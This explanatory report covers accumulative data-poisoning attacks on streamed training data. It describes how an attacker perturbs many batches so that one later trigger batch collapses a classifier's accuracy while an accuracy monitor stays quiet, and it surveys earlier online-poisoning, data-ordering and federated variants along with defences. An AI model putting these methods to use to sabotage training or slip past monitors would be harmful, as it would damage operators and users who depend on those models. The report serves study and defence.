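# Accumulative data-poisoning attacks on streamed training data

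## What is an accumulative poisoning attack?

An accumulative poisoning attack sabotages a machine-learning model that keeps training as new data arrives. The attacker makes small changes to a long run of training examples. Training on them barely affects the model's measured accuracy, but it shifts the model's parameters to a point where a single training step on a particular later batch causes a sudden, large loss of accuracy. Pang, Yang and colleagues introduced the attack in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) and tested it on image classifiers in simulation.

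### How a model trains

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the evidence on this attack comes from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Accuracy is the percentage of test images that the classifier puts in the right class.

A classifier's output depends on its parameters, which in a modern neural network are millions of numbers adjusted during training. Adjusting them requires a finer measure of error than right or wrong. The usual measure is the loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters a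 small enough step in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow, so the program takes a batch, a small group of examples (100 images in the experiments of Pang and colleagues), and makes one update from it:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. If a parameter is 2.0, its entry in the gradient is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. The general rule is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β∇L(Sₜ; θₜ), where θₜ is the parameters at step t, Sₜ is the batch, L is the loss and β is the learning rate. Real training programs usually add refinements such as momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next, but the formulas in this literature mostly omit them. An epoch is one full pass through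 the training data. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch is 500 updates.

Accumulative poisoning exploits the fact that the gradient in this rule depends on both the batch and the model's parameters when the batch arrives. The same hundred images can therefore produce a mild, useful update at one point in training and a damaging one at another.

### Fixed datasets and data streams

In the textbook case, training is offline. Someone collects a dataset, and the program trains on it many times in random order. An attacker must finish tampering with the data before training starts. Chance then determines which batch a tampered image lands in and what the model's parameters are at that point.

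Many systems instead train on a data stream, which arrives in batches that the program uses in order of arrival. A recommendation service, for example, may refresh its model on the latest user feedback, and a tool that predicts share prices has to follow the market. This is called online learning, a term that has nothing to do with the internet. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) points out two differences from the offline case. A change to one example affects every later state of the model, and the example's position in the stream matters, so an attacker can look for the positions where a change is most effective.

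A toy model with a single parameter θ shows how the order of batches affects training. Suppose batch A has the loss (θ − 1)², which pulls θ towards 1, and batch B has the loss (θ + 1)², which pulls it towards −1. θ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.25. Training on A and then on B takes θ to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Training on B first takes it to −0.5 and then to 0.25. Both runs use the same data, but the models end up on opposite sides of zero because the second gradient depends on where the first update left θ.

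The effect is large enough to matter in real networks. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) took control of the component that supplies batches to the training program and changed only their order, leaving every image and label intact. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, depending on the ordering rule. The same attack had almost no effect on a collection of news articles, so the effect varies considerably with the task. Still, if order alone can lower a classifier's accuracy by more than ten points, an attacker who knows the order in advance and can also edit the incoming data has many more ways to reduce accuracy.

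A stream also gives the attacker continued access. An offline attacker has to guess how training will unfold, but an adaptive attacker observes the model during training, so they can compute each poisoned batch against the current parameters and correct course at the next one. Pang and colleagues assume their attacker has this access, including knowledge of the current parameters. This is a demanding assumption, but theorists still use it. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), for example, also assumes an adversary who knows the model's current state.

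Many existing defences are also poorly suited to streamed data. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard methods for cleaning training data assume only a small fraction of the data is bad. That may be true of a large dataset as a whole, but it may not be true of the latest batch, since the attacker may have had access to every image in it.

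The streams in these experiments are simulated. Pang and colleagues trained models on standard datasets, much as in ordinary offline training. The main difference was that the attacker could see the model and intervene during training.

### Two kinds of data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may insert new examples, change existing ones or give them wrong labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts these attacks largely by the attacker's goal.

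Availability poisoning aims to lower a model's overall accuracy until nobody can use it. In an early example, researchers wrote training "spam" full of words that appear in legitimate messages, and the spam filter began to throw out legitimate mail. Wang and Chaudhuri give industrial sabotage as a possible motive for such attacks.

Other attacks make the model fail only on chosen inputs. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few particular examples, such as photographs of one person. Backdoor poisoning causes errors on any input that carries a certain mark, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which the attacker adds when the model is in use. Both are hard to notice because they leave general accuracy more or less intact.

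Accumulative poisoning aims to reduce a model's overall accuracy, but for most of its course it is as hard to notice as a backdoor. The resemblance has caused enough confusion that Pang and colleagues devote a section to it. Both attacks use something called a trigger. A backdoor trigger is a pattern in an input that the finished model classifies, so the attacker needs influence over both the training data and later inputs. The trigger of an accumulative attack is a batch of training data. It does its harm during training, through an update, after which the model performs badly on ordinary inputs that the attacker has never touched.

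### The accuracy monitor and the three stages

NIST notes that attacks on a model's overall accuracy are usually detectable because they cause a large drop in standard performance metrics. The natural safeguard for a model that trains on a stream is an accuracy monitor, which runs in the background and stops training when accuracy or loss leaves a set range.

A monitor of this sort should work reasonably well against greedy poisoning, in which the attacker tries to do as much damage as possible at each update without planning for later ones. A single poisoned batch can do only limited damage, so accuracy falls over several updates and the operator has time to step in. The accumulative attack gets around the monitor by separating the preparation from the damage, in three stages.

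The first is the burn-in phase, the initial training on clean data before the attack starts. Pang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 40 epochs, or 20,000 updates, and reached about 83% accuracy. The model then resembles a working system that its owner wants to keep up to date.

In the accumulative phase, which comes next, the attacker alters each clean batch as it arrives, before the model trains on it. For image data, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and uses projected gradient descent, a step-by-step search, to find pixel changes so small that a person would hardly see them. The update from each altered batch should resemble the one the clean batch would have produced, so that accuracy holds up. It should also move the parameters slightly closer to a region where training on the trigger batch will raise the loss on ordinary data. A single update has very little effect,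 so the attack depends on the effects adding up over many updates. Accuracy can fall during this phase as long as it stays within the range that the monitor tolerates. In their image experiments, Pang and colleagues ended the phase if accuracy fell below a set floor, for example 80% on CIFAR-10.

The last stage is the trigger batch, the single batch whose update causes the sudden loss of accuracy. Poisoning this batch makes the attack stronger, but it can also be clean, containing only correctly labelled, unaltered images. A model fresh from burn-in would probably improve slightly after training on the same clean batch. Inspecting the batch would reveal nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the model's parameters, which the earlier batches have altered.

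Monitoring accuracy does not reveal the preparation because accuracy measures how the model classifies now, not how its parameters will change on the next batch. Two models with nearly the same test accuracy can react very differently to the same update, and the accuracy drop appears only after the damaging update has been applied. Pang and colleagues therefore judge the attack by its single-step drop, which is test accuracy just before the update on the trigger batch minus test accuracy just after it. They describe the model as irreparably broken before anyone can react, which seems too strong if the operator can restore a saved copy. However, a copy saved late in the accumulative phase would still be sensitive to such an update.

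### The same attack in federated learning

Data can also reach a model indirectly, through federated learning. Many clients, such as mobile phones, compute updates on their own data, and a server combines these updates into a shared model without seeing the data. The server sends the current parameters to the clients in each round, so a malicious client learns them too. The client also returns an update, a long list of numbers in which a human reviewer is unlikely to spot anything odd.

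Pang and colleagues adapted their attack to federated learning by altering updates instead of images. The drop in accuracy they report at the front of the paper, from 82.09% to 27.66% in one step, comes from those experiments. When the attacker could alter only images, the largest single-step drop on CIFAR-10 was about twelve percentage points.

### Origin and later work

Tianyu Pang, Xiao Yang, Yinpeng Dong, Hang Su and Jun Zhu, all at Tsinghua University, presented the attack at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They cite earlier work on poisoning data streams for several kinds of online learner, to which they added the preparatory phase. They describe their strategy as well designed but straightforward, and present its simplicity as part of the warning, since an attacker would not need elaborate techniques.

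The main dedicated defence came two years later, in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), presented at the ICML conference. Zhu and colleagues observed that poisoned and clean images in a stream look almost alike, and that existing countermeasures treat both the same way, which somewhat impairs training on the clean ones. Their defence compares the current model's output for an image with that of an earlier saved version. The gap between the two outputs, which they call Memorization Discrepancy, tends to be larger for poisoned images, and the defence corrects incoming images for which it is suspiciously large. Jianing Zhu, the first author, is not the Jun Zhu who worked on the attack.

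The idea has remained somewhat marginal in the field. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks, sorts poisoning algorithms into six families, including label flipping and methods that use generative models. Accumulative poisoning fits none of them and gets a few sentences under "Others". The survey also lists it as a direction for future research, next to attacks on models that learn continually, but describes it slightly differently there, as poison that arrives over time and gradually shifts a model's behaviour while staying undetected. In the attack that Pang and colleagues designed, the gradual part does not show in the accuracy figures, and the change that matters to users comes all at once.

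## What must the attacker know and control?

The accumulative attacker must be able to observe the model as it trains, know a future batch in advance, and rewrite every image that arrives before that batch. This is much more than the ability to insert bad images into a training stream. Pang and colleagues spread these assumptions across the algorithm, the experiments and an appendix. They also limit the attacker, chiefly in how far each pixel may change and how far accuracy may fall.

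### What the attacker knows

The most demanding requirement is white-box access, which means that the attacker knows the model's current parameters. The attacker also needs the network's architecture and loss function to compute gradients for each incoming batch. The attacker reads the parameters but never changes them directly. The original attack uses the current model, but Zhu and colleagues also tried an attacker who works from an older saved copy.

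Formally, the algorithm takes only the burn-in parameters as input. An attacker who sees every batch could in principle compute the later parameters by running the same updates on a private copy of the model. But the training program in the experiments also crops and flips images at random, so the copy would drift from the real model unless the attacker knew those random choices. The experiments avoid this problem by letting the attacker read the real model throughout.

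The attacker also needs a validation batch, a set of held-out, labelled examples from the same distribution as the training data. The attacker wants to damage accuracy on images they will never see, and the validation batch stands in for those images. The choice of examples seems to matter little. When Pang and colleagues redrew the validation batch during the attack, a clean trigger batch lowered accuracy by 4.03 percentage points in a single step, compared with 3.95 without redrawing.

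The attacker must also have the trigger batch before the accumulative phase begins, because every step of that phase uses the gradient on that batch, even if the attacker leaves it clean. If the attacker poisons the batch, they can compute the changes once or keep improving them as the model's parameters shift.

Pang and colleagues' procedure implies that the attacker knows something about the accuracy monitor, although they do not list this as an assumption. The attacker must choose the accuracy floor at which preparation stops, which requires at least a rough idea of how much accuracy loss the operator will tolerate.

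### What the attacker controls

The attacker has to intercept each batch of images before it reaches the training program and hold it while computing the changes. Pang and colleagues took 2.47 seconds to compute the changes for a batch of 100 images on a single graphics card, using a short search of ten steps.

By default, the attacker alters every image in every batch of the accumulative phase. Pang and colleagues also tested smaller shares, down to 10%. Because the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, Zhu and colleagues class this as a delusive attack, an established term for poisoning that lowers overall accuracy by changing only the inputs.

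The attacker must also control when the trigger batch arrives, or at least know its place in the stream. In the formal algorithm, the trigger batch follows a fixed number of accumulative steps. In the experiments, these steps can end early if accuracy gets too low, and the attacker must then be able to send the trigger batch at that point. Data-ordering attacks rely only on the ability to decide when batches reach the model, which is separate from the ability to edit their contents.

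In a variant they call weight momentum, Pang and colleagues change a setting of the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates. For the accumulative phase, they raise the momentum factor, the share of each step that carries over into the next, from 0.9 to 1.1. After ten updates, a gradient's contribution shrinks to about 35% of its original size with a factor of 0.9 but grows to about 260% with a factor of 1.1. Editing images cannot change this setting, so the attacker would also need some control over the training program.

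Weight momentum raises the single-step drop from about 4 points to 8.2 with a clean trigger batch, and from 11.0 to 12.0 with a poisoned trigger batch at the largest perturbation budget tested. Results with and without weight momentum therefore apply to attackers with different powers, although the paper presents it as a simple technique for improving the attack.

In federated learning, where the attacker alters model updates, the attack requires more. The algorithm takes as inputs the honest updates that the clients would have returned and the list of clients that the server will select in each round, up to and including the round of the trigger. Pang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the random seeds, the numbers from which a program derives its supposedly random choices, and can therefore predict those choices. An attacker who controls only some of the clients also needs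 the other clients' updates, to subtract them and steer the total.

### The limits on the attacker

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attacker may make to any single pixel value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the condition is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the symbol on the left, the l-infinity norm, stands for the largest difference at any position in the image. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The attacker may change all of them, each by up to ε.

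Pang and colleagues scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and test budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 0.1. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 120 move anywhere between 112 and 128. A budget of 0.1 allows about 25 levels either way. They describe changes of all three sizes as hardly perceptible. For federated learning, where there is no image to look at, they instead cap the size of each update, because an attacker without a cap could easily wreck the model.

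Another limit applies to the model's performance during the accumulative phase:

loss on validation batch after the accumulative phase ≤ loss without it + γ

Here γ (gamma) is the largest rise in loss that the attacker allows. If the loss would have been 0.50 without the attack and γ is 0.10, the attacker must keep the loss at or below 0.60. The condition does not constrain the model's state after the trigger batch, when the attacker no longer needs to hide.

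In the image experiments, an accuracy floor replaces γ. The CIFAR-10 model has 83.38% accuracy after burn-in, so a floor of about 80% lets the attacker lower accuracy by a little over three points during preparation. This simulates a simple monitor that only compares accuracy with a single threshold. Crossing the floor ends the preparation but doesn't halt training, and the model still receives the trigger batch.

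With a clean trigger batch and weight momentum, accuracy just before the trigger averaged 78.39%, below the 80% floor, probably because accuracy is checked only after an update has already lowered it. A strict monitor set at 80% would have stopped at least some of those runs before the trigger batch arrived. This weakens the 8.2-point figure for clean trigger batches, but it does not undermine the attack as a whole, because most of the other variants, including the one with the 12-point drop, stayed above 80% on average.

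Zhu and colleagues instead monitor the training loss, and the attacker sends the trigger batch once the poisoned batches have pushed the loss past a threshold. On CIFAR-10, an undefended model reached that threshold after a single poisoned batch, but its average accuracy had by then already fallen from 86.3% to 75.7%. An accuracy monitor with a floor of 80% would probably have caught this. The attacks in the two papers target the same kind of model on the same images, but they have to meet quite different standards of concealment.

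### The poisoning ratio

The perturbation budget limits the change to each image and says nothing about how many images the attacker may change. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), a paper on defences, calls the share of the training set that the attacker poisons the poison budget, and reports that some defences fail when either budget is large. Pang and colleagues use the term poisoning ratio. For a single batch, it is the number of altered items divided by the number of items in the batch. For the whole of training, they give this formula:

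poisoning ratio = per-batch ratio × accumulative epochs ÷ (burn-in epochs + accumulative epochs)

In the paper's example, the model trains on clean data for 40 epochs, and then the attacker alters all the data for 2 epochs. The poisoned share is 100% × 2 ÷ (40 + 2), or about 4.8%. The example is based on a run from the federated experiments, but the arithmetic is the same for images. With 50,000 images per epoch, the model would process 2,000,000 clean images, counting repeats, and then 100,000 poisoned ones.

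The figure of 4.8% seems low next to those for attacks on fixed datasets, but Pang and colleagues warn that the ratio means something different in a stream. For fixed datasets, *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) reports that recent attacks on the overall accuracy of modern networks often require changes to a large proportion of the training data.

If an offline attacker poisons 4.8% of CIFAR-10's training set, or about 2,400 images, random shuffling spreads them through every epoch, so a batch of 100 contains about five poisoned images on average. The streaming attacker poisons nothing for the first 20,000 updates, then controls all 100 images in each of the next 1,000, with no clean batches in between to counteract the poisoning.

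The denominator is also somewhat arbitrary. Pang and colleagues ran some federated experiments with a burn-in phase of 100 epochs. If the attacker then poisoned two full epochs, the ratio would be 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%, although the attacker would have altered exactly as much data as before. Counting repeated images also makes the poisoned share look smaller. The simulated stream reuses the same 50,000 images, so an attacker who poisons every image for two epochs has altered the entire training set twice. By the offline definition, which counts the images in the dataset, the share is 100%.

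Measures based on time suit this attack better. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that the number of poisoned samples is a poor measure of effort when an attacker can easily produce more of them, for example by posting more material for a company to scrape. They propose measuring duration, the time from the first poisoned sample to the last, and earliness, the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection. If each update counts as one unit of time, two epochs of poisoning have a duration of 1,000, however long the burn-in phase was. Wang and Feizi designed their measures for attacks that make a model misclassify a chosen input, so their guarantees do not carry over directly, but duration does reflect the attacker's need for uninterrupted access.

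### How the attack differs from a backdoor

Pang and colleagues distinguish their attack from a backdoor in three ways. In the formulas, S_tri is the trigger data, S_val is the validation batch, and θ denotes the model's parameters. B(θ) denotes the parameters after a backdoor attack, and A(θ) denotes the parameters after an accumulative phase.

| | Backdoor attack | Accumulative attack |
|---|---|---|
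| When the trigger acts | When someone uses the model | During training, through one update |
| Data the attacker must reach | Training data and later inputs | Training data only |
| Objective | Make the loss on the trigger data as high as possible: max L(S_tri; B(θ)) | Make the gradients on the validation and trigger batches oppose each other: min ∇L(S_val; A(θ))ᵀ∇L(S_tri; A(θ)) |

The distinction between training and use was clearer in 2021 than it is now. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numerical features for other tasks. The backdoor stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the encoder, training it further for a particular purpose, on clean data that the attacker cannot tamper with. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to particular speakers, likewise notes that fine-tuning can serve as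 a trigger. In such cases, ordinary training on clean data activates the hidden fault, much as a clean trigger batch does in an accumulative attack.

The accumulative attacker must know the exact contents of the one batch they are working towards, whereas the attacker in *Poison-then-Hide* prepares the encoder with substitute data and does not choose the data for fine-tuning.

The comparison of data access holds for backdoors triggered by a patch in an image. However, Pang and colleagues also use the term "backdoor" for attacks that cause errors on specific, unaltered inputs. For these, the attacker needs to know the target input but does not have to change it. Wang and Feizi put such attacks in a separate class, which they call triggerless.

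More seriously, the table omits knowledge of the model, and the accumulative attack requires far more of it. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), which uses a common threat model for backdoors, the attacker contaminates part of a public dataset and has no access to the training procedure, the architecture or the model's internals. NIST treats an attacker's capabilities and knowledge as separate dimensions, and in a presentation on this classification Vassilev divides capabilities into control over the training set, the model and the source code, and query access. By these criteria, "training data only" describes just one part of what the accumulative attacker needs, and with weight momentum it doesn't fully describe even what they control.

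The best-supported difference between the two attacks is in their objectives. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) writes the backdoor objective as a term that preserves normal behaviour plus a weighted term that enforces the hidden behaviour. Pang and colleagues similarly combine a term for keeping accuracy with a weighted term for the trigger batch. But the weighted term in the backdoor objective concerns the answers the model gives to certain inputs with its current parameters, while the one in the accumulative objective concerns how the loss on ordinary data would change after one more parameter update.

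Neural Cleanse, an established backdoor detector, may miss the attack if it is run before the trigger batch arrives. It is designed to reconstruct the input pattern that sets off a model's hidden behaviour. A model at the end of the accumulative phase need not contain such a pattern, because the attacker has not trained it to respond to one.

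## What could earlier attacks on streamed data do?

The accumulative attack grew out of a short line of research on poisoning data streams, mostly published between 2018 and 2021. That research is now mostly of historical interest, but it helps explain what Pang and colleagues were trying to improve on.

### Choosing which examples to change

Wang and Chaudhuri published one of the first systematic studies of the problem in 2018. Their target is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total to pick one of two classes. The classifier updates its weights after every example. The attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and may rewrite up to K examples as long as every feature stays between −1 and 1.

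The attacker's goal depends on when people use the classifier. In the semi-online setting, nobody uses it until the stream ends, so the attacker only tries to maximise the error of the final weights. In the fully-online setting, people use the classifier throughout, so the attacker tries to maximise the total error over the whole stream.

In both settings, the attacker has to work out how a change to one example affects the weights many updates later. They use the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effect of the change on the next set of weights by the effect of those weights on the following set, and so on. The attacker then adjusts the example in small steps that increase the error. Choosing which examples to adjust is harder, because there are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to pick 40 positions in a stream of 400. Wang and Chaudhuri narrowed the search in three ways:

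- In the Incremental attack, the attacker finds the example with the largest effect on the objective, changes it slightly and repeats the search.
- In the Interval attack, they try out blocks of K consecutive examples and keep the block that does the most damage.
- In the Teach-and-Reinforce attack, they rewrite examples at the start of the stream to teach the classifier a wrong rule, then rewrite others at regular intervals to stop it recovering.

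The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits. The Incremental and Interval attacks worked best in the semi-online setting, and Teach-and-Reinforce worked best in the fully-online one. Attacks that ignored the order of the stream, or only flipped labels, did less damage than the best of these.

The learning rate strongly affected which positions were worth attacking. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the update number, the 400th update is 400 times smaller than the first for the same gradient. With this schedule, the Incremental and Interval attacks concentrated on the start of the stream. With a constant or slowly shrinking rate, the semi-online versions concentrated on the end, presumably because few clean examples remained to undo the changes.

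The semi-online attacker is the closest predecessor of the accumulative attacker, since both care about the model's accuracy at one late moment. But the semi-online attacker has no reason to keep accuracy high until then.

Pang and colleagues cite this paper as their example of greedy poisoning, but the label fits poorly. Wang and Chaudhuri use "greedy" only for how the Incremental attack selects its next example. The attacker still judges every change by its effect at the end of the stream or over the whole stream. The greedy attack that Pang and colleagues define has a much shorter horizon, because it maximises the loss on the validation batch after a single update.

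Knowing future data in the stream helps the attacker but isn't essential. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) also studied an attacker who sees the stream only up to the present and can add examples only at fixed positions. Filters that reject suspicious inputs worked well against this attacker when the two classes were easy to tell apart, but on harder problems the attacker could still do considerable damage.

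### Poisoning as a control problem

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2020; first posted in 2019) treated poisoning as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of how best to steer a system over time. The system's state consists of the model's current parameters and the sample that has just arrived. The attacker replaces that sample with a poisoned one, and the learner's update then produces the next state. The attacker can't see future samples or change earlier ones.

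Each step has a running cost, which the attacker wants to keep low:

running cost = size of the change to the sample + weight × distance of the model from the attacker's target

The target is a set of parameters the attacker wants the model to have, and the weight sets how much reaching it matters compared with keeping the changes small. The attacker minimises the sum of these costs over time. In the experiments, later costs are discounted by 1% per step, so a cost 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same cost now.

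The attacker's best action depends on samples that have not arrived yet, so the attacker has to guess them from past data. One solution is to plan with an explicit model of the learner. The attacker draws a plausible series of future samples from those already seen, computes the best changes to the whole series, and carries out only the first. When the next real sample arrives, the attacker plans again. This works well but requires solving a new optimisation problem at every step.

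The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to low total cost. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated streams to choose the poisoned sample directly from the current state. They used 1,000 samples collected before the attack to train it, and it needed no retraining afterwards.

They first tested both methods on a toy version of k-means clustering, which estimates the centres of groups in the data. The data had two groups, centred at −1 and +1. The learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them outwards to −3 and +3. The table gives the total discounted cost over 500 steps.

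| Attack | How the attacker chooses each change | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | No changes | 3,643 |
| Greedy | Minimises the current running cost | 3,372 |
| Planning | Plans against guessed future samples | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | Uses a network trained in advance | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | Plans with the true future samples | 1,256 |

Greedy poisoning reduced the cost by about 7%, while planning reduced it by about 65%. Planning without knowing future data worked almost as well as planning with the true stream. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the penalty for not knowing how the data are distributed shrinks as the attacker sees more samples.

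The pattern was similar on ten tasks with real data, five with k-means and five with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Planning matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven tasks where the computing budget allowed plans of 80 steps. On the other three, the plans covered only 20 steps, and reinforcement learning did better than planning. On all ten tasks, greedy poisoning was only slightly better than no attack.

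### What planning ahead gains

In the toy experiment, the planning attacker made large changes early, accepting high penalties to push the model quickly towards the target. Small changes were then enough to hold it there. The greedy attacker never made large early changes.

A simplified calculation with the same settings shows why. Suppose the model is a single number at distance 1 from the attacker's target, and each update moves it 1% of the way towards the current sample. Shifting the sample by s towards the target brings the model 0.01s closer. The greedy attacker minimises s² plus 10 times the squared distance that remains after the current step. The shift reduces the distance term by about 0.2s, so the best choice is s = 0.1, which brings the model only 0.001 closer.

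But the model also stays closer to the target during later steps. If each later update removes 1% of the remaining gain, and the attacker gives each step 1% less weight than the one before, the total benefit is about 50 times the immediate one. An attacker who counts the total benefit would shift the first sample by up to 5 instead of 0.1. The best shift is somewhat smaller, because the gain shrinks as the model approaches the target.

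This also suggests that giving the model's next state more weight could improve greedy poisoning. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti did this in *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), a later study of attackers who alter labels. Their greedy attacker looks only one update ahead but tunes the weight on that update by simulating attacks with past data. With the right weight, greedy attacks could be as effective as attacks by someone who knew the whole future stream. In the calculation above, multiplying the weight by 50 would have the same effect.

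Zhang and colleagues used a weak greedy baseline. For logistic regression, the running cost as printed depends on the model before the update, which the current sample cannot affect. An attacker who minimised that cost alone would therefore leave the sample unchanged. The experiments show that attackers benefit from considering long-term effects, but they don't show that every one-step attack is weak.

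Planning also doesn't make an attack harder to notice. The planner's objective penalises distance from the target model at every step, which favours corrupting the model as early as possible. If the target model is inaccurate, an accuracy monitor should detect the change.

### Changing only the order of clean data

Shumailov and colleagues posted their work on data ordering in April 2021, only two months before the accumulative attack, so the two are roughly contemporary. Besides reordering whole batches, they tried moving images between batches, for example by sorting the training set so that each batch contained images with similar losses. Because the attacker could not see the target model, they trained a smaller substitute on the same data and used the substitute's losses to rank the images.

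This did much more damage than reordering whole batches. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%, depending on the sorting rule. These figures overstate the attacked models' performance because they come from the first epoch, when the attacker was still recording the data. In almost all later epochs, the models did little better than guessing.

Shumailov and colleagues isolate the effect of batch order by expanding the result of one epoch as

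final parameters = starting parameters − β × (sum of gradients) + β² × (order-dependent term) + smaller terms

where β is the learning rate and the gradients in the sum are all taken at the starting parameters. The sum is the same in any order, but the next term is not. In the toy model with batches A and B at the start of this report, the two gradients cancel, so the order-dependent term accounts for the entire result, −0.25 or +0.25.

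In real training, changing batch order alone may do less harm than the twelve-point drop on CIFAR-10 suggests. In those runs, the attacker kept replaying the first epoch's batches in new orders. In other runs by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker reordered freshly drawn batches every epoch, and accuracy ended between 89.4% and 90.3%, close to normal. Repeating the same batches therefore probably caused much of the drop. Even with fresh data, moving individual images between batches reduced accuracy to 35% under one sorting rule and 11% under another.

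The weak point is therefore mainly the make-up of each batch. Training programs are built on the assumption that each batch is a fair random sample of the data, but operators rarely check this. An attacker with access to the storage system or the sampling code could break that assumption.

### The gap that remained in 2021

In the image experiments of Pang and colleagues, one greedily poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the perturbation budget. This supports their view that greedy poisoning leaves a monitor time to react. But the damage is slow partly because pixel changes are capped, since a single uncapped update in federated learning can wreck the model.

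Accuracy also doesn't always fall as steadily as the parameters move. Margiotta and colleagues analysed an attacker who pushes a linear classifier towards giving the opposite of every correct answer. In the idealised case of very large batches, the weights move in a straight line from the correct values to their exact negatives. Every prediction stays correct until the halfway point, just beyond which they are all wrong. Monitoring accuracy alone would therefore not reveal the attack until the collapse. The claim that greedy poisoning works gradually is reasonable for image classifiers with a small perturbation budget, but it doesn't hold in general.

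The earlier attacks were also limited to small models. Wang and Chaudhuri attacked linear classifiers and left neural networks to future work. Wang and colleagues used logistic regression, and Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression and k-means on data with at most 30 features.

Scaling up explicit planning would have been difficult. Planning 80 samples with 30 features each means choosing 2,400 numbers. Planning 80 batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images would mean choosing about 25 million pixel values, and testing each candidate plan would require 80 updates of a large network. Margiotta and colleagues tested attacks on modern image networks in 2023, but those attacks changed only labels.

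Shumailov and colleagues had damaged modern networks by 2021, but their strongest attack left accuracy near chance from the second epoch, which anyone monitoring accuracy would notice. Pang and colleagues required the attacker to keep accuracy within a set range while preparing the damage, a constraint that none of these earlier attackers faced.

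## How can small updates make one later batch destructive?

The attacker needs to measure how much harm the trigger batch would do if it arrived now. Pang and colleagues derive this measure by approximating the effect of a single update. Each poisoned batch then has to increase that harm slightly while preserving the model's current accuracy.

### The effect of one update

Suppose the trigger batch arrives when the model's parameters are θ. Let g_val be the gradient of the loss on the validation batch and g_tri the gradient of the loss on the trigger batch, both computed at θ. The update uses only the trigger batch and changes the parameters by −β g_tri, where β is the learning rate.

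Over a short distance, a function changes by roughly its gradient times the distance moved. This first-order approximation treats the loss as a flat slope and ignores its curvature. For the validation loss, it gives

validation loss after the update ≈ validation loss before − β g_valᵀ g_tri

The term g_valᵀ g_tri is an inner product. To compute it, multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add up the results. The rise in validation loss is therefore approximately

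damage ≈ −β g_valᵀ g_tri

If the gradients point in roughly the same direction, the inner product is positive and the validation loss falls. This normally happens with clean data, because a step that improves the model on one batch tends to improve it on similar images. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the update lowers the loss on the trigger batch but raises it on the data the validation batch represents.

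The formula is also used outside of attacks. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) used it to estimate how much each piece of training text helps a language model. About 16% of the scored text had a negative value, meaning that training on it made the model worse on the validation text, even though others had already cleaned the collection. Some of this text was junk, such as strings of meaningless numbers, but some looked normal. So a batch can do harm without an attacker, although the harm is usually small.

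### Changing the parameters as well as the batch

A greedy attacker takes θ as given and alters the images in the trigger batch to turn g_tri as far away from g_val as the perturbation budget allows.

Both gradients also depend on θ, however. The accumulative phase moves the model to new parameters θ′, at which the same two batches produce a more harmful pair of gradients. The attacker's problem is to

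minimise g_val(θ′)ᵀ g_tri(θ′)

subject to: validation loss at θ′ ≤ validation loss at θ + γ

The attacker controls θ′ only through the poisoned batches, and may also alter the trigger batch. As before, γ is the most the attacker lets the loss rise during preparation. Gradients tend to be large where the loss is high, so without this limit the attacker could solve the problem by wrecking the model early, but that would set off the accuracy monitor.

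The inner product of the two gradients equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker can therefore change it by making the gradients point in more opposed directions, making them longer, or both.

### An example with two parameters

A model with two parameters, u and s, is enough to show the effect. Let

validation loss = ½ eˢ u²

trigger loss = ½ eˢ (u − 1)²

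The validation loss is lowest at u = 0 and the trigger loss at u = 1, so the two batches' gradients have opposite signs when u is between 0 and 1. The parameter s controls how steep both losses are. Suppose u and the learning rate are both 0.1.

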